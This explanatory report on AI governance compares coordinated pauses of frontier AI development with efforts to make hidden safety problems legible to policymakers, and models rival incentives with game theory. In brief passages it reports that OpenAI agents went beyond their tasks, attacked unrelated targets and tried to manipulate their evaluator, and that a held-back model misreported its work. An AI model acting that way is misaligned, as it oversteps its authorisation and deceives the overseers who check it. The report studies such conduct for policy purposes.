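# Pausing AI development and making overlooked safety problems visible to policymakers: how feasible is each?

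## The two strategies and the people they must persuade

Pausing AI development and making overlooked safety problems visible are two strategies for keeping AI from advancing faster than the work that makes it safe. Supporters of a pause want rival companies and governments to jointly stop or deliberately slow development of the most capable AI systems. Supporters of the other strategy try to explain safety problems that company leaders and policymakers cannot yet see or understand, so that they do not approve a system with such a problem unsolved. Both strategies depend on persuading a fairly small number of people with the power to hold a system back.

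In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed a more cautious statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, and wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The chief executives of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, called for slower development that September. The strategy of making hidden problems visible began less publicly, in discussions among AI safety researchers about which problems deserve their time.

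### Basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The set of frontier models keeps changing. GPT-4 was in it in 2023 but no longer is. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls Astra a frontier model and describes Sol, launched alongside it, as an efficient model for everyday work.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a very large body of data. This stage is also the most expensive and time-consuming, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Later stages shape the model's behaviour. Running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, called inference, is separate from training, so a company can halt training while its existing models stay in service.

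Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers often use it to set thresholds, such as 10^25 operations, because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 317 years on one chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, or less than twelve days on 10,000 such chips working together. But compute measures what goes into training and is only a rough guide to what the resulting model can do. OpenAI proposed thresholds based on perplexity, used alongside other tests, in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

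Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. A much-discussed alignment failure in 2026 involved OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, a group of agents allegedly went beyond their assigned tasks, launched cyber activities against unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system assessing them.

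Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive tasks. OpenAI treats it as a future technology and warns that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned superintelligence. On that view, solving alignment would not settle whether people should build it.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve or build their successors, comes in degrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal speed limit to prevent the "full" form, in which no human takes part. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by Eli Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, quotes Amodei's range, from models that write code for filtering data to models that build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei places current systems short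 of the far end. Some acceleration is already measurable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

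### One model, two kinds of problem

In September 2026 OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release but then held back. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Nearly two months later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The fault in the earlier model was a legible problem because the company's leaders could recognise it and understand why it mattered, and they acted on it.

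Suppose the same model also reasons badly about questions for which nobody has a test, such as how to weigh the interests of people not yet born, and its users come to rely on its judgement. No executive or official has thought about this, and the few researchers who have cannot explain it briefly. This would be an illegible problem, one so obscure or hard to understand that leaders may approve the model without solving it. The review that caught the first fault would miss this one, and the people in charge could release the model in good faith.

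A pause would stop a named activity, such as training or releasing the model, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. It would delay the harm from both faults, including the one that nobody in charge has noticed, which is its main attraction for people who expect unpleasant surprises. But a delay doesn't repair anything, and the second fault would remain after the pause unless somebody had used the time to find it or, if the pause ends on a list of conditions, had put it on the list. The checkpoints that Amodei proposed in September have the same difficulty. As NDTV Profit describes them, a model that reaches a defined capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance, and somebody has to specify those properties.

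To make the second fault visible, a researcher might build a test that exposes it, or find a way to explain it to the people who approve releases. This would delay the model only if they then chose to wait. The strategy therefore assumes that decision makers will hold back a system when they can see that a serious safety problem is unsolved. This report calls that the halt assumption. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the assumption, though it is one case, and the company had a replacement ready within two months.

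In a second case, Anthropic decided in November to postpone pretraining of its next frontier model to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model operates, from theft. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. If that is true, leaders will sometimes act on a problem they understand before it has hurt anyone. But weight theft and software vulnerabilities are among the easiest safety problems to understand, so Anthropic's response to them is weak evidence of how it would treat a less familiar problem.

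### Who can stop or delay a model

A company's leaders have the most direct control over the models it builds. Without a new law, they can postpone a training run, withhold a release or restrict what staff do with a model internally. The board, in turn, can replace the chief executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a recent example at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Chief executive Jensen Huang resigned as the board reportedly prepared to remove him over a scandal unrelated to model safety, and returned 11 days later after President Donald Trump had lobbied the board directly. Shareholders matter too, now that Anthropic's stock trades publicly. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reports. One day's price is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors punish every delay.

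Legislatures can bind all the companies in their jurisdiction at once, but in Congress an advocate may have to persuade several committee chairs, each responsible for part of AI policy. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* covers a dispute over whether a new committee should handle AI after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the new committee to protect their own jurisdictions. Advocates can also approach state legislatures and governors, who may move faster than Congress.

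Presidents, prime ministers and the departments under them can act more quickly than legislatures. They can issue orders, control exports and bring companies into negotiations. But their successors can reverse these actions. WFTV notes that Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office.

An official who is convinced that a model is dangerous may still lack the legal authority to stop it. Amodei wants US legislation to grant that authority. As Mathur describes the proposal, regulators could block commercial releases as well as internal training and use if they judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with employee-like access. They would have no veto, but they would be very important to the strategy of making problems visible, because executives and officials would learn about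 many faults from them.

A treaty or a looser arrangement between states could cover developers in more than one country. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI, and suggests a new international standards body instead.

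The two strategies require persuading different numbers of these people. A researcher who makes a problem visible can achieve something by persuading one company's safety team, even if nobody else listens. A coordinated pause, in which rivals stop on condition that the others do, needs agreement from the leaders of every important developer, or from governments that can compel them. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because a company that holds back its own model over a newly visible problem puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. OpenAI complains that it paused training in September at what it calls a real competitive cost, without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

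### Tractability and three other questions

Tractability is how much progress towards a goal an additional unit of effort is expected to buy. For a goal that an advocate either reaches or does not, a simple version is:

tractability = (p₁ − p₀) × G ÷ E

Here p₀ is the chance of success without the extra effort, p₁ is the chance with it, G is the amount of progress that success would bring, and E is the effort.

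Lifland considers a rule under which developers must wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. If the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A six-week delay to one pretraining run, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. To compare the two, we can treat them as delays to the same thing and use invented percentages for what a small group could achieve in a year. If the group could raise the chance of the waiting rule from 10% to 12%, its work would add 0.02 × 60 days, or 1.2 days, of expected delay. If it could instead raise the chance that another company postpones a training run from 50% to 60%, its work would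 add 0.10 × 2.5 days, or a quarter of a day. In this example, the rule is almost five times as tractable, even though it is far less likely to happen.

Lifland's figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The example still shows why the likelihood of an outcome can be a poor guide to whether it is worth working on. A pause can even be likely but intractable. Suppose that governments would halt frontier training only after a catastrophic accident, and that the chance of this is 40%. A campaign that leaves the chance at 40% has contributed nothing, since p₁ − p₀ is zero, even if the pause then happens. In real cases, an advocate's contribution is harder to judge. Watchdogs had urged the industry to slow down for years before Anthropic postponed its training run, but a series of alarming incidents had added to the pressure, so we can't tell from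 the delay alone how much of it, if any, the watchdogs caused.

Whether a pause is desirable is a separate question from whether it is feasible. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first applies mainly to a pause that other countries ignore, while the other two would count against a pause even if everyone joined it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, asks Amodei to separate desirability from feasibility by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about desirability. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to signal seriousness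 to China before negotiations.

A goal is neglected when others put little effort into it. Neglected goals are often, but not always, more tractable, because the first people to work on something tend to find the easy gains. Slowing frontier AI development is no longer an obscure cause now that 1,386 industry employees have signed a statement about it. A hidden safety problem is more likely to be neglected, since whatever hides it from policymakers may also hide it from researchers and funders. But it may also be neglected because everyone who tried to explain it failed, in which case another year of trying could achieve very little.

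As of early December 2026, leading companies are voluntarily delaying some of their work, but no binding pause exists. Anthropic has put its pretraining run on hold until January, or longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, though UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continues. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI cut off its models' internet access and then resumed the training it had stopped in September, Bloomberg reports. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) points out that the AI accord six technology executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary. The US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus.

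## What counts as a pause

People who argue about pausing AI often have different things in mind. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate among forecasters, activists and others who all thought AI was dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. The word is still unclear in 2026, when companies have "paused" training runs, product releases and ordinary engineering projects. These pauses have very different effects on how fast AI advances.

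### Five variables

The effect of a pause depends on who stops, which activity they stop, what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who can check compliance.

The effect of a pause depends on which activity it halts. A company that halts only releases can still use its new model internally, including to build the next one. If it halts pretraining, it can still improve existing models through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on set tasks. Astral Codex Ten describes one objection to halting training, which is that chips would keep improving in the meantime, so companies could make one sudden jump when the halt ends instead of advancing gradually. Researchers call this a compute overhang. The objection is weaker if the pause also restricts the supply of chips.

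A pause can start or end on a set date, on a test result or when somebody judges that it should. A date is easy to check, but it arrives whether or not anyone has solved the problem. A condition such as "until the model is secure" is tied to the problem, but somebody must decide when the company has met it. If the company decides for itself, outsiders have little basis for disputing the decision.

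These variables distinguish several things that people call a pause. In a unilateral delay, one company stops and sets its own terms. A conditional pause ends when a stated condition is met, however many companies observe it. In a coordinated pause, several rival companies or states stop together, each on condition that the others do. In a slowdown, work continues but more slowly than it could. A ban, such as the one in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has no built-in end. These categories overlap. A coordinated pause can also be conditional, and a short compulsory wait after every new model would be a series of small pauses that adds up to a slowdown.

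The effect of a halt depends on what the company would have done otherwise. Most people in the debate thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If they were right, every company could have observed the six-month pause requested in the 2023 open letter without delaying any models.

### The 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed a pause with a different trigger. Frontier developers would all stop certain work whenever one of them found a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model.

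1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people, finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the result, from the developer itself, from a public announcement or through a third party, and take the same measures with their own similar models.
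4. During the pause, developers isolate the model, guard it against theft, investigate why it failed and try to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

If one company's model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, its two closest rivals would have to stop training models of similar size and design, even if none of those models had failed a test. This requirement makes the scheme burdensome to join, but it also stops a rival from reaching the same capability a month later while the first company is still investigating.

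Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause, which involve much the same steps in much the same order but differ in who enforces them. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions and hold one another to the agreement. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, which enforces an agreement to pause if any developer fails the auditor's tests. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause, and the state enforces them.

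The hardest practical problem is deciding when a model has failed. A threshold set too low would keep stopping the industry for minor findings, while one set too high would let a dangerous model pass. Alaga and Schuett call this one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme and leave it open, along with what makes two models "similar". They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause on detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but experts can easily agree on that without agreeing on what "sufficiently" means. Participants also could not recall a model once its developer had let anyone download it, so they would have to keep their frontier models closed. Testing takes time and companies want to release quickly, so Alaga and Schuett expect some companies to skip the tests unless whistleblowers or an outside body can expose them.

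The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. If rival companies agree to withhold products, a court might treat them as a cartel, whatever their motives. Alaga and Schuett think passing the test results through a third party could avoid some of this difficulty. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that his company did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin giving the public confidence in its safety, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He may be right about measures that each company can take alone, but a joint limit on how fast everyone advances could still violate antitrust law.

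### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown, which he distinguished from a pause. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Altman made the same distinction two days later, though he accepted that pacing means going more slowly than a company could.

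Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models provide rich evidence of what can go wrong, and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. AI's growing part in building new AI and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face changed his mind about the urgency.

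His plan had three steps. First, frontier companies would admit outside ("embedded") evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The steps could overlap, and some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation is slow. The plan covered who should slow down and who should check, but not what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last or what would end it.

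The November essay filled some of these gaps with five principles for US legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model, started using one internally, or released one. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and have the blocking powers described earlier. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory.

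The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the central passage, under which a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future frontier models during a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen that period substantially. Amodei prefers this to a simple ban on using AI to improve AI because companies have used AI for minor parts of that work for years, and a ban would catch a great deal of harmless activity.

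Under the fifth principle, a developer whose model reached a set level of capability could not train it further or deploy it "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted by WPXI). States could pass stricter laws, since Amodei wants a federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

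In the same essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet a law that blocks training at a threshold until safety catches up would impose a conditional pause, with a named activity, a trigger and an end. He rejects a general halt that applies regardless of what the models can do. His disagreement with supporters of a pause is therefore partly about the trigger, but it is still large. Under his law, companies would continue until they reached a threshold, while Lifland, for instance, wants research and development to stop as soon as possible.

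thezvi doubts that the first two principles would constrain a company that did not want to be constrained. The major laboratories already test their models, he points out, so compulsory tests matter only if failing one has consequences, and he does not know how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not game. The power to block training would supply a consequence. It would still leave open what counts as failing, as in the 2023 scheme.

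### Limits tied to a model's capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one way to define a threshold on 22 November. He wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Perplexity, as explained earlier, measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, also known as cross-entropy loss:

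log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

The test text is divided into N tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gave probability p₁ to the correct first token, p₂ to the correct second token, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The differences in score look small. If the scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the models gave the correct token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 45% at 0.8.

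Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation, not the limit he proposes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he has named no first limit and no date. As an example, he says developers might be allowed to pass the limit once they have a successor to the monitors that look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

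One company's score is hard to compare with another's, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, so that the logarithms add up to −120 for both. If one company's software divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other's divides it into 120, the first model scores 0.80 and the second scores 1.00, which makes the second look much weaker. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but companies also train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

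Even a perfectly comparable score would miss much of what makes a model capable. Pachocki acknowledges, in the list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress then came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of it. This is a strong reason to insist on the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal. Perplexity may still be a better basis for limits than training compute, as a METR employee quoted by thezvi argues in a personal capacity, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of compute.

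Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into company policy on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, but developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future, and they think every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to the same. In passages translated in Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they add that laboratories should not decide alone how far superintelligence should exceed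 people.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would verify that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. According to the article, the main difference from Amodei's plan is that OpenAI would have the laboratories agree on limits among themselves, while Amodei would have the law impose them. Both plans amount to a conditional pause that begins when a model reaches a threshold, and neither yet has a number for the threshold.

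### The voluntary pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted training twice in 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). The two-week pause covered a clearly defined activity and period, but OpenAI had chosen both.

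The September pause was broader and vaguer. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, and would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Only OpenAI could judge whether it had met that condition. OpenAI later complained that it could not tell what its rivals were doing, as one would expect after a pause that nobody else had agreed to join.

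OpenAI has since started writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that a run is safe enough, before each frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, Free Press Journal reports. If OpenAI cancels runs that lack a convincing case, this is a standing trigger for a pause, though the company both writes the argument and acts on it. Brockman also said that OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects for a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. That was a reassignment of engineers, which may have improved security but does not show that frontier training stopped.

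Anthropic is delaying a specific activity, its next pretraining run, for at least six weeks. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The passage does not define that standard, so outsiders will have difficulty telling in January whether Anthropic has met it. One commenter on the post asks whether the company has simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replies that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Parekh writes that these researchers include several of its most senior capability leads. Moving them is better evidence of a real sacrifice than delaying a training run whose planned date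 only Anthropic could see.

In its smallest and most precise commitment, Anthropic says that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can continue. However, Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and it describes its voluntary measures as experiments that it may not keep. Amodei argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and says that the period may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

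Häggström finds the offer almost absurdly small. He generously assumes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and that nothing advances during each wait. On those assumptions, the rule would add 6 × 14 = 84 days of delay, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress would add 360 to 540. Lifland estimated that a wait of that longer length would add only about two months in total, so the multiplication probably overstates the delay under both versions. Häggström mainly objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors have to do the same.

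Anthropic has paused general releases until it improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests. The pause has a condition for ending, but again the company itself judges when it has met that condition. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that stronger models require, once committed the company to pausing development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A pause therefore now depends on how close its rivals are, as well as on its own safeguards. In November, Amodei gave an even looser assurance that "we would stop"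 if he ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, but he named no test that would change his mind. thezvi sees no explanation of why Anthropic would recognise that moment if it came.

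## Whether rivals have reason to stop together

A side that has agreed to a coordinated pause might still gain by secretly continuing development, and it knows its rivals face the same temptation. Many critics think this makes such a pause infeasible, even if it is desirable.

### The impossibility argument

An essay on the discussion site LessWrong, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, takes this criticism furthest. Its author accepts that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous, but argues that no rational, self-preserving actor could choose to pause anyway. A pause would need four things, and the author thinks all four are missing:

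1. The contest between rivals continues indefinitely, so that a cheat has future cooperation to lose.
2. Each side can verify that the others are complying.
3. Pausing is the rational choice for each side.
4. Uncertainty favours caution.

The second condition depends on monitoring methods, which are a separate subject. The other three are claims about incentives and can be tested with a simple game.

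### One game with two possible outcomes

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. If both pause, each gets 60. If one races alone and succeeds, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race and all goes well, they share the benefits and get 50 each. But racing may end in catastrophe, which leaves both sides with −L. Let q be the chance of catastrophe when one side races alone, and assume for now that it is the same when both race.

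A side whose rival is pausing gets 60 if it pauses too. If it races, it can expect (1 − q) × 100 − q × L. Keeping the pause is therefore the best reply when

q ≥ 40 ÷ (100 + L)

The threshold is a 20% chance of catastrophe if L is 100, and 4% if L is 900. The table shows what one side can expect below and above the 4% threshold.

| One side's expected payoff when L = 900 | q = 2% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
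| Both sides pause | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 80 | 0 |
| Both sides race | 31 | −45 |
| It pauses while its rival races | −18 | −90 |

At 2%, racing is better whatever the rival does. It brings 80 instead of 60 if the rival pauses, and 31 instead of −18 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides race and get 31, although each would get 60 if both paused.

At 10%, a side that broke a mutual pause would cut its payoff from 60 to 0, so neither side has a reason to break the pause. But if the rival races, racing too is still less bad than pausing. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others will turn up.

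A philosophy teacher's post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, generalizes this threshold. If catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, both measured against a world where nobody builds superintelligence, a mutual pause is stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + k). That is 10% if k is 9 and 1% if k is 99. In the game above, with L at 900, winning is 40 better than a mutual pause and catastrophe is 960 worse, so k is 24 and the threshold is 4%. The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That would be true only if catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

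These calculations use each side's own estimate of the risk, which may be far from the true risk. Suppose one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 2%. The second will race, and if the first realises this, it will race too, even though it expects a payoff of −45. The less worried side decides the outcome, so evidence of danger that convinces only one government may change very little.

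The chance of catastrophe could also be higher when both sides race, because each has to hurry. If it rose from 10% to 15%, joining a rival's race would be worth −92.5, slightly worse than the −90 from letting the rival race alone. Each side would then do best to pause, regardless of what the other did. This five-point change has a large effect on the result, and nobody knows these probabilities that precisely.

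### A contest that somebody can end

The essay's first condition comes from the folk theorem of repeated games. Players who would cheat each other in a single round may cooperate if they expect to meet again and care enough about the future. According to the author, the theorem requires a positive chance that the game will continue forever. The author thinks the prospect of repeated play explains why nuclear deterrence has held, but that AI is different because the first side to pass some level of capability might improve so quickly that nobody could catch up, leaving no later rounds in which to punish it.

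That is too strict. A game with a 95% chance of continuing after each round is certain to end eventually, but it lasts 20 rounds on average, which may be long enough to make cheating unprofitable. The better point, made in a footnote, is that this game would end because a player chose to end it and gained by doing so.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study a contest with an ending of this general kind. In their model, published by the research organisation RAND, two countries repeatedly choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. In each round there is a chance of 1 − p that one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first to develop it gets A and the other gets B, and both pay a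 cost c if either has accelerated. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. Until AGI arrives, a country earns C in each round if both keep to the baseline, and F if it alone accelerates. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when

((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) × (1 − p) ÷ p < C − F

In an example with A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.25 and c = 10, a country that accelerated alone in a single round would expect to gain 0.25 × 80 = 20 and lose 10, so the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. With many rounds and a 10% chance of AGI in each, restraint is stable as long as C exceeds F by a little more than 1.1. If the chance is 50%, C must exceed F by more than 10. Countries can therefore cooperate even though AGI would end the game, but restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer.

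C might not exceed F, since a country that accelerates alone could earn more from its better products in the meantime. The condition is easier to meet if each country threatens to accelerate permanently after the other's first violation. With that threat, and when AGI is very unlikely in any one round, the condition is met if both countries earn more from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration.

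This only partly answers the essay. In Abraham and colleagues' model somebody always develops AGI, so the countries choose only between a faster and a slower race, and the slower race is closer to a slowdown than to a pause. The chance of reaching AGI in a given round is the same at either pace, which leaves out the possibility that most troubles the essay's author, that a country could bring AGI forward by cheating. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China and reaches a gloomier result. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes cumulative existential risks.

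The first condition matters much less if the race is a stag hunt. With q at 10% and L at 900, a side that breaks a mutual pause is immediately worse off, so nobody needs to threaten it with future punishment. Below the threshold, however, cooperation depends on the game continuing.

### Whether pausing is rational

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* grants the first two conditions for the sake of argument and applies a rule called minimax regret to the third. Regret is the difference between what an actor got and the most it could have got by choosing differently, and the rule is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret. In the essay's comparison, a side that pauses may discover that its rival has secretly built superintelligence and gained permanent dominance, which has enormous but finite value. A side that cheats may face sanctions or military strikes if caught, which is a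 much smaller loss. Cheating therefore has the smaller maximum regret.

The author has not really granted the second condition, because the calculation still assumes that nobody can rule out secret cheating. It also leaves out the chance that the winner's own AI destroys the winner. When a commenter objected to this, the author conceded that the calculation assumes winning has a positive value.

Adding the possibility of catastrophe to the game above reverses the result. A side's largest possible regret from pausing is 50, if its rival races safely and it could have had a share. Its largest possible regret from racing is 60 + L, if its rival was pausing and the race ends in disaster. Under minimax regret, each side should therefore pause for any positive L. But this is weak support for pausing, because the rule ignores probabilities. It favours whichever side of the argument can describe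 the larger loss, and the result would be the same if the chance of disaster were one in a billion.

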